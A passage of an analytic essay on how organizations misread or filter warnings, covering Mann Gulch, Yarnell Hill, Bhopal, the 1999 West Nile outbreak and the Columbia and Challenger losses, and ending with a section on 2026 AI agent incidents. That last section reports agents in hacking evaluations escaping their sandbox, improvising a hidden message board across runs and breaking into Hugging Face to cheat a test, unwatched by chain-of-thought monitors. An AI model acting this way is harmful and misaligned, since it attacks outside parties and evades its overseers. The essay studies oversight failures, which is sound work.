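Thomas Basbøll compared Weick's articles with Maclean's book and disputed the claim that the men clung to a "stubborn belief" in a 10:00 fire. According to Basbøll (2015), in *Error and Blame, part 1*, Maclean says that smokejumpers called every fire they jumped on a "ten o'clock fire". The phrase expressed their general attitude, not an assessment of this fire. The Forest Service had also followed a "10:00 a.m. policy" since the 1930s. Within about an hour of landing, the men had given up hope of finishing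 by morning. Weick wrote in 1996 that they had ignored larger flames and louder noise, but Basbøll could find no passage in which they ignore such clues. The fire became deadly where the terrain hid it from them.

Basbøll had already criticized Weick in a 2010 paper. According to Foss (2010), in *Pomo Periscope XX*, that paper alleged "significant instances of plagiarism and misreading" in Weick's work. As Holt and Cornelissen summarize it, Maclean describes the men as confident and at ease rather than panicking, even as the fire approached, and some of them dropped their tools well before Dodge told them to. If so, Dodge's order can't have made those men lose their identity as firefighters.

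These objections seriously undermine the claim that the crew held stubbornly to a belief, but a weaker version might be true. In the passage Basbøll quotes from Maclean, the men expected the job to take longer because they would have to attack the fire from the rear. They could still have underrated the danger to their lives. But to call that a mistake, Weick would need to show that they had evidence of the danger, and for most of the time only Dodge and Harrison seem to have had much evidence.

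Some readers defend Weick's article as a way to get people thinking. Basbøll replies that the article makes people think only because they believe its story.

The sources are also weak on what the men thought. Maclean began collecting documents in 1976, long after Dodge had died. When he took Sallee and Rumsey back to the gulch, they remembered what happened before they reached safety less accurately than what came after. A member of the official inquiry had persuaded both to change their testimony about timing, and one recovered watch read 5:42, not 5:56. Nobody could ask the 13 men who died whether they had felt like firefighters without their tools, and Weick writes only that the men "may have felt" their world losing its order.

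### Yarnell Hill: a crew that stayed together

On 30 June 2013 a wildfire at Yarnell Hill in Arizona killed 19 members of the Granite Mountain Hotshots. The crew were fully trained and worked together throughout each season, so they should have been safer than the men at Mann Gulch if the loss of roles caused the deaths there. *The collapse of sensemaking at Yarnell Hill* (Parrish, Clark and Holloway, 2020) compares the two fires, relying mainly on the official investigation.

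The hotshots had been "in the black", on ground that had already burned and couldn't burn again. They left it to walk to a ranch that firefighters considered "bomb proof", and a ridge hid the fire from them on the way. At 2:02 p.m. forecasters had warned of possible thunderstorms with winds of 35 to 45 miles an hour, but those winds did not come. At 3:26 they warned of winds of 40 to 50. The wind began to shift at about 3:50, and the investigators thought the crew might have taken this for the wind change that had been forecast, but the main gust front didn't reach the south end of the fire until 4:30.

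The commanders may have been mistaken in a different way. They had heard that the hotshots were in the black and assumed they had stayed there. For the last half hour the commanders had almost no direct information about the hotshots' position, and the silence probably seemed normal on a crowded radio network. A large air tanker carrying 11,400 gallons of fire suppressant was circling nearby, but the people aboard didn't know where the hotshots were or whether they needed help.

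Yarnell Hill therefore suggests that a crew can stay close and well organized and still die because its account of the fire is wrong. It also shows that groups working on the same emergency can hold different accounts of it, each of which seems reasonable to the group that holds it.

Parrish and colleagues propose a further mechanism, the "trigger trap". In a fire that keeps changing the weather around it, each change makes people start sensemaking over before they have finished interpreting the last one. The idea is plausible, but their own evidence doesn't fit it well. If the hotshots mistook the early wind shift for the forecast one, they had stopped reinterpreting too soon. The crew's only survivor was serving as a lookout elsewhere, so why the others left the burned ground remains conjecture.

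### What fixes a frame in place: Bhopal

Staff at a factory can hold an account for years, whereas people at a fire may have only minutes to form one. In December 1984 methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic chemical, leaked from Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Water had entered a storage tank after workers cleaned a pipe without inserting a metal plate to block the flow. Weick used press reports and Paul Shrivastava's book on the disaster to identify three influences that can keep people holding the same account.

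The most detailed mechanism is commitment. When people freely take an action that is public and hard to reverse, they look for a strong justification, which then becomes an assumption they no longer examine. Someone who has announced that a gauge is broken will be slow to consider that it might be working. Managers at Bhopal had publicly declared that they had corrected every safety violation in a 1982 report. They later disconnected the refrigeration that kept the chemical cool, which they treated as a fairly safe way to save money. They had also committed themselves to secrecy, partly to avoid "unnecessary" alarm. Staff turned on the warning siren only once gas was leaking into the air, turned it off after five minutes, and restarted it only after gas had been escaping for 90 minutes.

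Available skills, which Weick calls capacity, matter because people tend to notice problems they can do something about. The plant had cut its operating staff from 12 to 6 per shift, which left fewer people to walk around and investigate. Anyone who did would have heard gurgling in the tank and felt their eyes water. The plant relied on watering eyes to detect leaks, but those in charge paid little attention to this sign.

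Expectations can be self-fulfilling. Senior managers thought the plant unimportant and spent little on it. Skilled workers became discouraged and left, maintenance got worse, and the plant became more dangerous. The original assumption was about the plant's commercial value, so a review of safety assumptions alone might have missed it.

Weick (2010) later added, in *Reflections on Enacted Sensemaking in the Bhopal Disaster*, that people at the plant doubted too little, seldom updated their beliefs and accepted barely plausible explanations. This resembles the adjustment model of anchoring, in which people stop adjusting at the first plausible value.

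None of this shows how much the frames contributed to the disaster. Managers who fully understood the danger might have silenced the siren because they feared panic. Understaffing and a warm tank could have led to disaster even if everyone on duty had judged the leak correctly. Weick concedes that crises have many causes and that sensemaking may play only a small part. He defends exaggerating the human contribution because doing so may help people find new ways to prevent crises. His approach is a sensible way to look for safety improvements, but it can't establish what caused a particular accident.

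The claim about commitment is testable. If it is right, people who have publicly called a system safe should revise that view more slowly than colleagues with the same evidence who have made no such statement. Weick's article does not make that comparison.

### Accounts that fit any outcome

Weick's explanation of Mann Gulch would be hard to refute because it can accommodate almost anything the men did. If they had kept marching towards the river, he could have said they were keeping the wrong frame, and because they scattered, he says their frame had collapsed. Weick attributes Dodge's survival to improvisation and argues that the escape fire matched all four of the Forest Service's guidelines for emergencies "if we stretch a bit". But the men who ran were also trying to follow one of those guidelines, which was to get to the top of a ridge, where there is less fuel.

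Choosing a fatal fire as the case adds to the problem. If smokejumpers called every fire a 10:00 fire, they had the same expectation of all the fires that everyone survived. Showing that the expectation was dangerous would require comparing crews that held it firmly with crews that didn't, including crews that survived.

Holt and Cornelissen similarly complain that Weick selected events by "loose criteria of plausibility" to suit the lessons he wanted to teach. Their main criticism, which draws on the philosopher Martin Heidegger, is that sensemaking researchers treat sense as something useful, produced by thinking and recovered after a breakdown. This view leaves out moods such as anxiety, which can make people aware that something is wrong before they can say what. It also leaves out questions about the purpose of the work, such as why anyone should fight a remote fire instead of letting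 it burn out.

The question about purpose is useful because a crew's goal can be part of its frame. Since 1949 the Forest Service has prioritized crews' safety over putting out fires, which gives a foreman a reason to leave before the danger is certain. The point about mood is harder to use because people also feel uneasy on days when nothing happens, and Holt and Cornelissen don't estimate how much more common unease is before a disaster. They also acknowledge having no direct evidence of the men's moods in the gulch.

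Evidence that people held a wrong frame is stronger when it includes records made at the time, facts that contradicted the frame, and another group that interpreted the same facts differently. Investigators found all three after a disease outbreak in New York.

### West Nile virus in New York

In August 1999 a doctor at a hospital in Queens noticed an unusual number of elderly patients with brain inflammation and muscle weakness, and called the city's health department. On 3 September the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) announced that the cause was St. Louis encephalitis, a disease that mosquitoes spread from birds to people. The actual cause was West Nile virus, a close relative that nobody had found in the Western Hemisphere before. It made at least 62 people ill and killed seven of them.

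Birds, especially crows, had been dying in the area since early summer, and a state wildlife pathologist examined about 400 of them in August alone. *West Nile Virus Outbreak* (2000), a report by GAO, the investigative arm of the US Congress, describes what happened next.

| Date in 1999 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 7 September | A state veterinarian asks colleagues whether birds died in earlier outbreaks of St. Louis encephalitis, and all say no |
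| 9 September | The head pathologist at the Bronx Zoo phones CDC about dead birds, and a section chief refers her to another laboratory |
| 10 September | A CDC ecologist tells city staff that the bird deaths and the human disease are probably a coincidence |
| 14–15 September | Two federal animal laboratories find a virus in the birds that does not match St. Louis encephalitis |
| 16 September | The state laboratory sends patients' brain tissue to a researcher in California |
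| 23 September | The researcher and CDC begin to conclude that the human disease is not St. Louis encephalitis |
| Week of 27 September | CDC confirms a "West Nile-like" virus in both people and birds |

Everyone agreed that St. Louis encephalitis was not known to kill birds. CDC officials, who considered the diagnosis settled, inferred that the birds were dying of something else. Someone who thought the bird deaths were part of the same outbreak could have inferred that the diagnosis was wrong.

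Invented figures can show how much that difference could matter. Suppose that West Nile at first seems 1,000 times less likely than St. Louis encephalitis. The early antibody tests barely separate the two, because they can react to related viruses. If mass bird deaths at the same place and time are 100 times more likely with West Nile, they raise the odds of West Nile to 1 to 10, or about 9%. The state laboratory also looked repeatedly for genetic material from the St. Louis virus and found none. If that result is ten times more likely with West Nile, the odds become even. An investigator who never considers West Nile will make neither calculation, and will have to explain away the bird deaths and the negative tests separately.

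The original diagnosis was still reasonable. CDC's laboratory had the materials to test for West Nile, but that was one of about 30 viruses it could have included in its first tests, and the result it got fitted a disease already known in the United States. Other experts told GAO that leaving out West Nile had made sense. The argument that CDC made a mistake is stronger for mid-September, when the contrary evidence had accumulated. Even then, further tests would have added to the load on a laboratory that received over 1,200 samples from New York that year instead of the usual 10 to 20.

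The wrong frame also did not lead officials to treat the outbreak as minor. The city began spraying against mosquitoes on the day of the announcement, and the same measures worked against both viruses. The main change after the correction was a warning about mosquitoes that bite during the day. Focusing on one disease may have harmed some patients by delaying other diagnoses. The state laboratory tested 95 people with suspected viral infections and found that 16 had viruses other than West Nile.

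An outsider, state officials and CDC itself all helped correct CDC's diagnosis. The zoo's pathologist suspected a link early and worried about her staff, one of whom had pricked himself with a needle while putting down a dying flamingo. She kept calling laboratories until the US Army's infectious disease institute agreed to examine the virus. State officials also had doubts and brought in the California researcher, and CDC was already retesting samples against more viruses. On 21 September a Connecticut laboratory made the same mistake as CDC and reported St. Louis encephalitis in a dead crow, but the report helped because it implied that the virus in people might be killing birds after all.

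CDC objected that GAO had given too much weight to the link with the animals, because tests on human samples were pointing to a different virus at the same time. GAO agreed that those tests were important but maintained that the animal evidence had been critical to the timing of the correct diagnosis. The animal evidence also helped prompt some of the human tests, since the researchers who suggested sending brain tissue to California had just heard that a federal laboratory couldn't identify the virus in the birds.

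## How organizations filter and relabel warnings

The Bronx Zoo's pathologist had to keep phoning laboratories because officials elsewhere thought the diagnosis was settled. The same division can arise within one organization, when some people are alarmed but the decision-makers are not. Seven astronauts died when the space shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), engineers had asked three times during the 16-day flight for photographs of the damaged wing. Managers thought that, at worst, some tiles would need replacing after landing.

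A warning can weaken in several ways as it passes from the person who notices a danger to the person who decides what to do. Psychologists have tested some of these in experiments, but the evidence for others comes mostly from accidents.

### From the person who notices to the person who decides

Sometimes nobody has the whole warning. In *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (1976), the sociologist Barry Turner looked for common features in public inquiries into three British disasters and found rigid beliefs, neglected complaints from outsiders, and distractions that drew attention away from the real hazard. In one of these disasters, at Hixon in 1968, an express train hit a road transporter carrying a 120-ton transformer, and 11 people died. The railway had designed its automatic crossing to give drivers 24 seconds' notice of a train, but the transporter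 needed longer than that to cross, and its crew did not know that they should phone the signalman first.

Turner called the years before such an event an incubation period, in which facts that contradict accepted beliefs about a danger accumulate without anyone putting them together. The blogger ccrm90 stresses in *Disaster Incubation* that people may know about these facts but neglect them or treat them with fatalism. *A incubação dos desastres*, a set of slides on Turner's later work with Nick Pidgeon, adds that some people know more about the risks than others, so a disaster may surprise some and not others.

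When information is split between departments, a company can judge a serious problem minor even if nobody reasons badly. In the earlier example of a company's alerts, the probability that an alert was serious was 5% given one telling sign and 71% given two independent signs. If two departments see one sign each, both can correctly report "probably nothing", even though their combined evidence indicates that the alert is probably serious. Turner's evidence is weaker than this arithmetic, because organizations that never had a disaster may have just as much scattered information.

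People may also keep bad news to themselves. In an experiment that the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser reported in 1970, students had to tell another participant to phone home, where either good or bad news was waiting. The students were more likely to say which kind of news it was when it was good, and Rosen and Tesser called this reluctance to pass on bad news the "mum effect". An employee with bad news for a boss has more to lose than these students did. Frances Milliken and colleagues interviewed 40 employees for a study published in 2003, and 85% recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a superior. Neither study shows how often this reluctance hides a serious danger.

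Summaries lose detail even when everyone wants to pass the warning on. In a 2015 experiment, Mehdi Moussaïd and colleagues had chains of ten people tell one another about triclosan, a controversial antibacterial chemical. The messages became shorter and less accurate, and people reshaped them to fit their own views of the risk. Retelling can therefore make a danger look larger or smaller, and it will tend to look smaller if the people relaying the warning already think the danger is small.

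The way people categorize a problem can determine who deals with it before anyone has assessed it. On 18 November 1987, a fire under a wooden escalator at King's Cross Underground station in London killed 31 people, and the London Fire Brigade eventually sent more than 150 firefighters. Staff habitually called small escalator fires "smoulderings". According to Human Factors 101's *King's Cross Fire*, they dealt with fires themselves instead of calling the fire brigade, and the official inquiry criticized managers for regarding fires as inevitable.

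Staff had some reason from experience to call a fire a "smouldering". London Underground recorded more than 400 escalator fires or smouldering incidents between 1958 and 1987, or more than one a month, according to BTW Media. A passage reproduced by Working With Crowds describes burn marks on the escalator from many earlier fires that had gone out. But even if none of those 400 incidents killed anyone, by the rule of three up to one in 133 could be deadly, or about one every ten years. We can't tell from this case how much the word itself mattered, since hundreds of harmless fires might have made staff complacent whatever they called them.

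Repeated false alarms can also cause alarm fatigue. In an experiment that James Bliss and colleagues published in 1995, participants busy with another task heard alarms that were genuine 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. Most answered alarms at roughly the rate at which they were genuine. If 5% of alarms are genuine and answering is worthwhile whenever the chance of an emergency exceeds 1%, people should answer every alarm. Someone who instead matches the 5% rate by answering alarms at random will miss 95% of the emergencies.

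In a 2015 study, Christopher Bonafide and colleagues filmed nurses in a children's hospital and found a similar pattern. Nurses responded more slowly to an alarm when they had heard more alarms needing no action in the previous two hours. Nurses who hear many alarms may also be busier, so alarm fatigue may not explain the whole delay.

Finally, a high severity level can stop work, which gives people a reason to prefer a low one. Experiments suggest that people resist unwelcome conclusions. In 1992 Peter Ditto and David Lopez had students test themselves for an invented enzyme deficiency, and those who got an unwelcome result took longer to accept it and repeated the test more often. The evidence that managers choose severity levels in the same way comes mainly from cases. In these, either a deadline or an honest belief that the problem is minor could often explain the low rating.

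### Normalization of deviance

Diane Vaughan, a sociologist, developed the idea of normalization of deviance in a 1996 book on the loss of the shuttle Challenger. The O-rings that sealed the booster joints were not designed to erode, so the first erosion was a warning. Engineers analysed it, decided that the joint could tolerate the damage, and continued flights while they worked on a fix. Because of that precedent, they treated similar damage on later flights as expected, and when worse damage did no harm, they widened the range they considered acceptable.

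A shuttle launch in January 1985 shows how an organization can discount a strong warning. After three nights of unprecedented cold, hot gas eroded the primary O-ring and reached the secondary one. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board calls this an indication that the joint had nearly failed. At the time, engineers concluded that the erosion of the primary ring was within the range they had seen before, that the secondary ring was undamaged, and that such cold was unlikely to return to Florida. Collecting better temperature data became a low priority. In the month before Challenger's last launch, NASA closed the problem in its reporting system.

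This differs from ordinary rule-breaking, in which a worker knowingly skips a check. NASA's engineers documented the anomalies and took them through formal reviews, whose members signed their approval. It also differs from normalcy bias, because the engineers recognized the damage as abnormal and came to accept it only over several years. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (NASA, 2006) summarizes a related idea of Vaughan's, "structural secrecy", as a lack of communication within the layers of the agency's administration.

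The Board found the same pattern in how NASA treated foam. Pieces of insulating foam broke off the shuttle's large external tank during launch. The original design rules prohibited the tank from shedding debris that could endanger the shuttle, and parts of the shuttle's heat shield were so fragile that a thumbnail could mark them. NASA's description of the problem changed over two decades.

| Date | Event | NASA's classification |
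|---|---|---|
| April 1981 | Debris hits the first shuttle flight, and NASA replaces more than 300 tiles | A serious danger |
| December 1990 | Foam comes off about ten areas of the tank | A "turnaround" issue, meaning maintenance between flights |
| June 1992 | Foam makes the largest gouge yet found in the tiles | An accepted risk, according to one office; not a safety issue, according to another |
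| 1993 | The tank sheds foam on two flights | "In-family", or within experience |
| October 2002 | A large piece of foam hits a booster | An "action", which need not delay the next launch |

According to NASA's history, Vaughan wrote most of the chapter of the Board's report that compares the two accidents, so the chapter is not independent confirmation of her theory. The two cases also differed in that engineers had documented their growing concern about the O-rings, while the Board found no similar record for the foam.

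Experiments published in 2008 by Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley support part of the theory. They described a space mission that had narrowly escaped failure by luck, and participants, who included NASA staff, judged its manager about as favourably as one whose mission had simply succeeded. People who knew that earlier missions had survived a hazard were also more willing to take the same risk. These experiments concern individuals, so they don't test Vaughan's claim that official reviews turn such judgments into precedents.

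A few safe flights are some evidence of safety, but it is a mistake to treat them as strong evidence. By October 2002 NASA knew of four flights on which foam had come off the "bipod ramp", a wedge of foam near the front of the tank, and all four had returned safely. If each such loss had an even chance of destroying the shuttle, four safe returns in a row would still happen one time in 16. Engineers had also measured the gouges in the tiles, which gave them better evidence than survival alone. But those measurements revealed little about the wing's front edge, whose panels were made of a different material, reinforced carbon-carbon.

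### The foam strike on Columbia

About 82 seconds after Columbia took off on 16 January 2003, a piece of foam from the bipod ramp hit its left wing. Photo analysts noticed the strike on film the next morning and were alarmed, because they had never seen such a large piece hit a shuttle so late in its ascent. No camera showed exactly where it had hit, and one that might have helped was out of focus.

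The classification system worked at first. United Space Alliance, a contractor, labelled the strike "out-of-family", which required engineers to examine it, and they formed a Debris Assessment Team. But that same afternoon, before anyone had analysed the damage, senior managers decided the matter could wait until after the holiday weekend, though Boeing's engineers worked through it anyway.

The engineers assessing the foam strike used a formula called Crater, which predicts how deeply debris will penetrate a tile. It had been tested on pieces of up to 3 cubic inches, and the foam was about 400 times as large. Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile. The team discounted the result because the formula usually overestimated damage from small debris and ignored the tile's tougher bottom layer. Another formula, based on tests with ice, suggested that debris hitting the carbon panels at more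 than 15 degrees would go through them. In one scenario, the foam hit a panel at 21 degrees, but the team judged that it would not penetrate because foam is less dense than ice. The engineers themselves reinterpreted both alarming results before any manager saw them.

They still wanted photographs, which military cameras might be able to take. Bob Page, who chaired the photo analysts' group, asked Wayne Hale, a manager, for them on 17 January. On 21 January Bob White, a contractor's manager, asked Lambert Austin, who headed the shuttle's systems integration office. That afternoon Rodney Rocha, the Debris Assessment Team's NASA co-chair, emailed the engineering managers to ask whether they could "beg" for outside help.

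Hale and Austin both contacted the Defense Department, which began looking for suitable equipment. Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team, then asked several managers whether they had a "requirement" for images. None said they did, and she did not ask the Debris Assessment Team. On the morning of 22 January, NASA cancelled its request to the military within 90 minutes of making it. Ham later said she had not known that the team wanted images. Rocha had sent his request through the engineering department instead of the mission's chain of command, and managers took it for an engineer's wish rather than an operational need.

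On 24 January the team briefed the chief manager of the Mission Evaluation Room, which provided engineering support, for 40 minutes. So many engineers came that some stood in the hallway. One slide had a title about "conservatism" in the test data, and only its last line showed that the foam was hundreds of times larger than anything in those tests. An hour later, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the manager summarized the briefing for Ham's team in three minutes. He mentioned "a lot of uncertainty", but when Ham asked whether the damage was only a turnaround issue, he said it was. The official minutes left out the discussion of the strike.

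Reluctance to pass on bad news also played a part. Rocha wrote an email calling the refusal to seek images "bordering on irresponsible", but showed it to a colleague instead of sending it, because he did not want to jump the chain of command. Bob Daugherty, a landing gear specialist at another NASA centre, simulated landings with two flat tyres. He sent the favourable results to a wide group and the worst ones only to his managers and a few engineers.

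But filtering explains only part of what happened, because some warnings did reach Ham. She had called the reasons for continuing to fly after the October strike "lousy". A few hours after NASA cancelled the request, Austin told her by email that NASA had never been able to rule out catastrophic damage from debris. The engineers were also not sure that Columbia was doomed. By 27 January they had agreed that their analysis showed no threat to the flight, although most still wanted photographs.

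The Board concluded that schedule pressure may have influenced how managers classified the October foam loss. NASA had promised to launch a section of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and its headquarters had sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the date. The photo analysts had recommended calling the foam loss an "in-flight anomaly", which NASA would have had to resolve or prove harmless before flying again. Managers made it an "action" instead, with a deadline that eventually slipped past the next two launches. During Columbia's flight, most of Ham's questions about the foam concerned the next mission, which she was due to help manage.

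### Proving danger or proving safety

Ham doubted that anyone could help the crew even if photographs revealed serious damage. That belief made the photographs seem useless, however likely the damage was. Their expected benefit depends on several quantities multiplied together:

chance of fatal damage × chance the photographs lead to its discovery × chance of saving the crew × value of saving them

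If the third number is zero, so is the product. Suppose instead that the chance of fatal damage was 1% and each of the other two chances was 50%. Photographs would then have had a 1 in 400 chance of saving the crew, so they were worth taking if losing the crew was more than 400 times as bad as interrupting some experiments.

After the accident, the Board asked NASA whether a rescue had been possible. NASA's team judged that Columbia's crew could have stayed in orbit until 15 February and that another shuttle, Atlantis, could have been ready by 10 February. The plan assumed that photographs would be inconclusive and that a spacewalk would then reveal the damage. It would have required a flawless countdown and exposed a second crew to the same danger from foam. The Board called the plan "challenging but feasible". No one had studied the question during the flight, and nobody in the mission's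 chain of command had the security clearance to know what military cameras could show.

Engineers assessing the damage to the shuttle Columbia heard that NASA would seek images only if they had a "mandatory need", a term that most of the team could not define for the accident investigation board. They had to show that the damage was serious before they could get the photographs they wanted to assess it. In the board's view, this reversed the usual burden of proof, since engineers normally have to show that a flight is safe. The engineers who opposed Challenger's launch had also been expected to prove that it was unsafe.

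The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose the engineers put the chance of fatal damage at 10%. If the flight continues as normal unless someone shows that fatal damage is more likely than not, managers don't have to act. If it continues as normal only when someone shows that the chance is below 1%, they do. Any estimate between 1% and 50% leads to opposite results under these two rules.

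Requiring proof of safety for everything would be a mistake too, because no one can prove that a shuttle is free of danger. The threshold for escalation set out earlier suggests that a precaution should require less evidence the fewer resources it takes and the more useful it is. Very little evidence of damage should be enough to justify taking a photograph, even though an emergency rescue would need strong evidence.

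### Why organizations must filter

NASA could not have treated every anomaly as an emergency. Shuttles returned with an average of 143 gouges in their tiles, 31 of them more than an inch across. The agency's list of critical items had 5,396 entries, and 4,222 of them concerned failures that could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew. The Board complained that the list was too long to manage. Sending every item to top managers would have made the foam hard to notice among thousands of other warnings.

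Suppose an organization records 10,000 anomalies a year, ten of them serious, and its director has time to examine 100. If staff choose 100 at random, the director will see one serious anomaly every ten years on average. An excellent filter that passes on 90% of the serious anomalies and 0.9% of the minor ones will send the director about 99 a year, but still miss one of the ten serious ones. If serious warnings must pass through three managers who each independently pass on 90% of them, about 27% will never reach the director.

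NASA's filter also caught real problems. The agency stopped launches, sometimes for months, over wiring faults and cracked metal parts that could clearly lead to the loss of a shuttle. Because NASA accepted delays for problems it had labeled serious, schedule pressure alone can't explain why it kept flying with the foam problem.

One sign of a harmful filter is that people choose a label based on the consequences of using it. In the October decision, would managers still have chosen "action" if the next launch had been a year away? The Board could not say for certain, but it found that NASA had classed every earlier loss of bipod foam that it knew about as an anomaly.

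People can also misapply a sound category. NASA defined an "in-family" problem as one that staff had already experienced, analysed and understood. Staff treated foam loss as in-family, but engineers had only plenty of experience with it and did not understand why the foam came off. During Columbia's flight, staff compared the strike with the one in October because the pieces seemed similar in size, although the October piece had hit a booster and Columbia's had hit a wing.

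A good filter also lets people check what it has rejected. By the rule of three, a company that reopens a random 300 dismissed alerts and finds nothing serious can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of all its dismissed alerts are serious. NASA made this kind of check difficult, because its problem-reporting database included only the foam strikes that someone had declared anomalies. When the Board had NASA review its old launch images, NASA found two losses of bipod foam that nobody had noticed. After the October 2002 strike, NASA's safety office put the chance of losing foam from that area on the next flight at 1%, although NASA had taken no corrective action. The Board counted seven losses in 72 flights with usable images, or about 10%.

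## How people judged the AI incidents of 2026

Within nine days in July 2026, three organizations discovered that AI agents they were testing had acted against real companies or people on the internet. An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools over many steps with little human direction. On 20 July OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, linked its agents to a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 24 July Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, identified three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems. On 28 July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found that an agent had tried to get malicious code into a public software project.

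All of this happened during capability evaluations that tested how well the models could hack. The testers had switched off some safeguards to find the limits of the models' skill. Agents in such a test are supposed to probe networks and search for passwords, so behaviour that would alarm security staff at an ordinary company was weaker evidence of trouble here. The people who saw it had better reasons for calm than is obvious now.

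### Eight weeks of warnings at OpenAI

The agents in OpenAI's hacking tests were supposed to work alone and without internet access. In a technical report of 26 August, OpenAI describes what its staff noticed and did as agents broke both restrictions, first in training and then in the tests.

| Date in 2026 | What staff knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent was using an improvised message board, and there had been forbidden internet access | No known report to the leaders of incident response |
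| 27 June | An alert led responders to a hacking evaluation whose agents were using an internal service as a message board | On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop |
| 5 July | The service had crashed after an administrator-level compromise | Responders took it offline, withdrew the agents' credentials and had it rebuilt |
| 7 July | The rebuilt service blocked the known weaknesses | Staff resumed the cyber evaluations |
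| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A new alert showed unusual activity by internal accounts | Staff investigated and began stopping evaluations |
| 20 July | Login details that the agents had stored matched some that Hugging Face knew an attacker had taken | OpenAI told Hugging Face and began containment |

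The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, less than a week after the evaluations resumed.

The filtering of warnings fits this history better than the other mechanisms discussed so far. By the end of June, people at OpenAI had noticed agents exchanging messages at least twice. Yet according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know in early July that the message board existed or why it mattered.

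OpenAI has not explained where the information stopped being passed on. Somebody may have played it down, or passing it on may have been nobody's job. The company's planned changes suggest that responsibility was unclear. They specify which teams must join a response, who can stop a run, and when work must pause after severe alerts. OpenAI also concedes that agents' behaviour does not always fit its categories of safety and security incidents. Notes passed between agents, for example, might concern the researchers who study how models behave or the security staff who protect the network, and each group could assume the other was handling them. But companies usually tighten their procedures after an accident whatever caused it, so these changes are only indirect evidence.

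### The decision not to stop

The on-call staff's advice of 27 June looks worst in hindsight. OpenAI's report does not give their reasons, and the advice alone does not show how serious they thought the activity was.

The alert was for scanning of the internal network, which would be a strong sign of an attack in most companies. During a hacking test, such scanning is much more likely to be harmless, so its likelihood ratio is closer to 1. The message board deserved more weight because nothing in the test required agents in separate runs to communicate.

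It is also unclear whether stopping the run would have prevented the break-in. Suppose that stopping always does 1 unit of harm and that an attack on another company does 500. If stopping were certain to prevent the attack, it would be worthwhile when the probability of an attack was above 0.2%. If stopping had only a one in ten chance of preventing it, the threshold would be 2%. The second assumption may be more realistic, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from runs that started on or after 7 July, and the model behind most of the attack had already learned in training to communicate through unauthorized channels. Stopping one run in June would have helped mainly if it had led senior staff to ask what the agents were doing.

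Workload is another possible explanation, since the 27th was a Saturday and fewer people may have been on duty. To assess this, an outsider would need to know how many alerts the staff were handling and how many proved harmless. Weekend staffing doesn't explain much by itself, though, because the forceful response of 5 July came on the Sunday of a holiday weekend.

### A serious problem of the wrong kind

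Nobody at OpenAI seems to have treated the discovery of 5 July as minor. Responders took the service offline that day, and the company reported the flaw to the software's developer the next day. But they seem to have misjudged what kind of problem they had. They repaired the vulnerable software, but the agents could share whatever they learned and were likely to find another weakness. The rebuild happened to erase the message board. Within about a day of the restart, agents had reached the internet again, and by the end of 8 July they had a new board.

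Although this resembles a breakdown in sensemaking, filtering is enough to explain the leaders' error on the available evidence. They apparently did not know about the message board, and "a compromised service" was a fair description of what they did know. To show that they held on to a wrong account, an investigator would need evidence that they knew of facts that contradicted it, such as the agents' messages, and dismissed them.

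Anchoring is a less likely explanation. If the leaders had not heard the advice of 27 June, it can't have kept their own estimate low, and their response on 5 July doesn't suggest that their estimate was low.

OpenAI's enquiry of 17 July is a better example of a limited frame. In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said Hugging Face's announcement was about an AI agent that had compromised Hugging Face's systems. Someone who knew this, and also knew what OpenAI's agents had been doing since May, might have suspected a connection. OpenAI instead asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data might be at risk. That was a sensible question, and many other organizations also run AI agents. But OpenAI considered that it might be the source of the attack only after a new alert and a match between login details.

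### Familiar cheating

OpenAI's staff also had a familiar explanation for odd behaviour. Models often reward hack, meaning they earn credit for a task in a way its designers did not intend. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account published with the technical report, says that AI systems were doing this a decade ago and that most cases are simple shortcuts, such as finding an answer on a public website. People who have seen many such cases will reasonably expect the next one to be similar.

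The agents in the Hugging Face incident were trying to cheat on a test, so "reward hacking" was the correct category. But the category covers both copying an answer from a website and breaking into a company, so it gives little indication of how serious an incident is. London Underground's word "smouldering" gave similarly little indication of how serious a fire was.

Normalcy bias would mean that staff treated the message board as more ordinary than it was. To test this, an investigator would need to know how often agents set up such channels in harmless runs, and how common staff thought they were at the time. OpenAI searched its training records after the break-in and found that agents without an official collaboration tool had rarely improvised one. This made the message board a stronger sign of trouble than ordinary cheating, but the on-call staff in June didn't have the results of that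 search and may have had no way of knowing this.

The evidence for normalization of deviance, which developed over years at NASA, is weaker. OpenAI's published history of warnings before the restart covers about six weeks and includes one known decision to let an evaluation continue. It doesn't show staff enforcing a rule at first and then relaxing it. Incentives are also hard to assess. People have a reason to keep an evaluation running, because stopping it delays research, but OpenAI's accounts describe no schedule pressure like that documented at NASA.

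### Eleven days without an alarm

Agents were breaking the rules again by 8 July, but no alert exposed them until 19 July. The lack of an alert during those 11 days was poor evidence that the repair had worked, because violations were unlikely to be detected. OpenAI had AI monitors that read models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, but was not running them on these evaluations.

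According to OpenAI, the monitors it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had already used what it learned from the incident to make its monitoring better at detecting this kind of behaviour. A fairer test would use incidents that the monitors' designers had not studied.

OpenAI's two accounts also differ in how strongly they criticize the earlier decisions. The technical report says some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, while the shorter account says they "should have". Both passages mention the benefit of hindsight. The people who compiled this history knew which alerts had preceded a break-in, and they did not publish the comparable alerts that came to nothing. The on-call staff's advice of 27 June would look more reasonable if they had correctly dismissed hundreds of similar alerts, and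 much less reasonable if this was the only time they had seen agents in separate runs exchanging messages.

### What outside investigators could see

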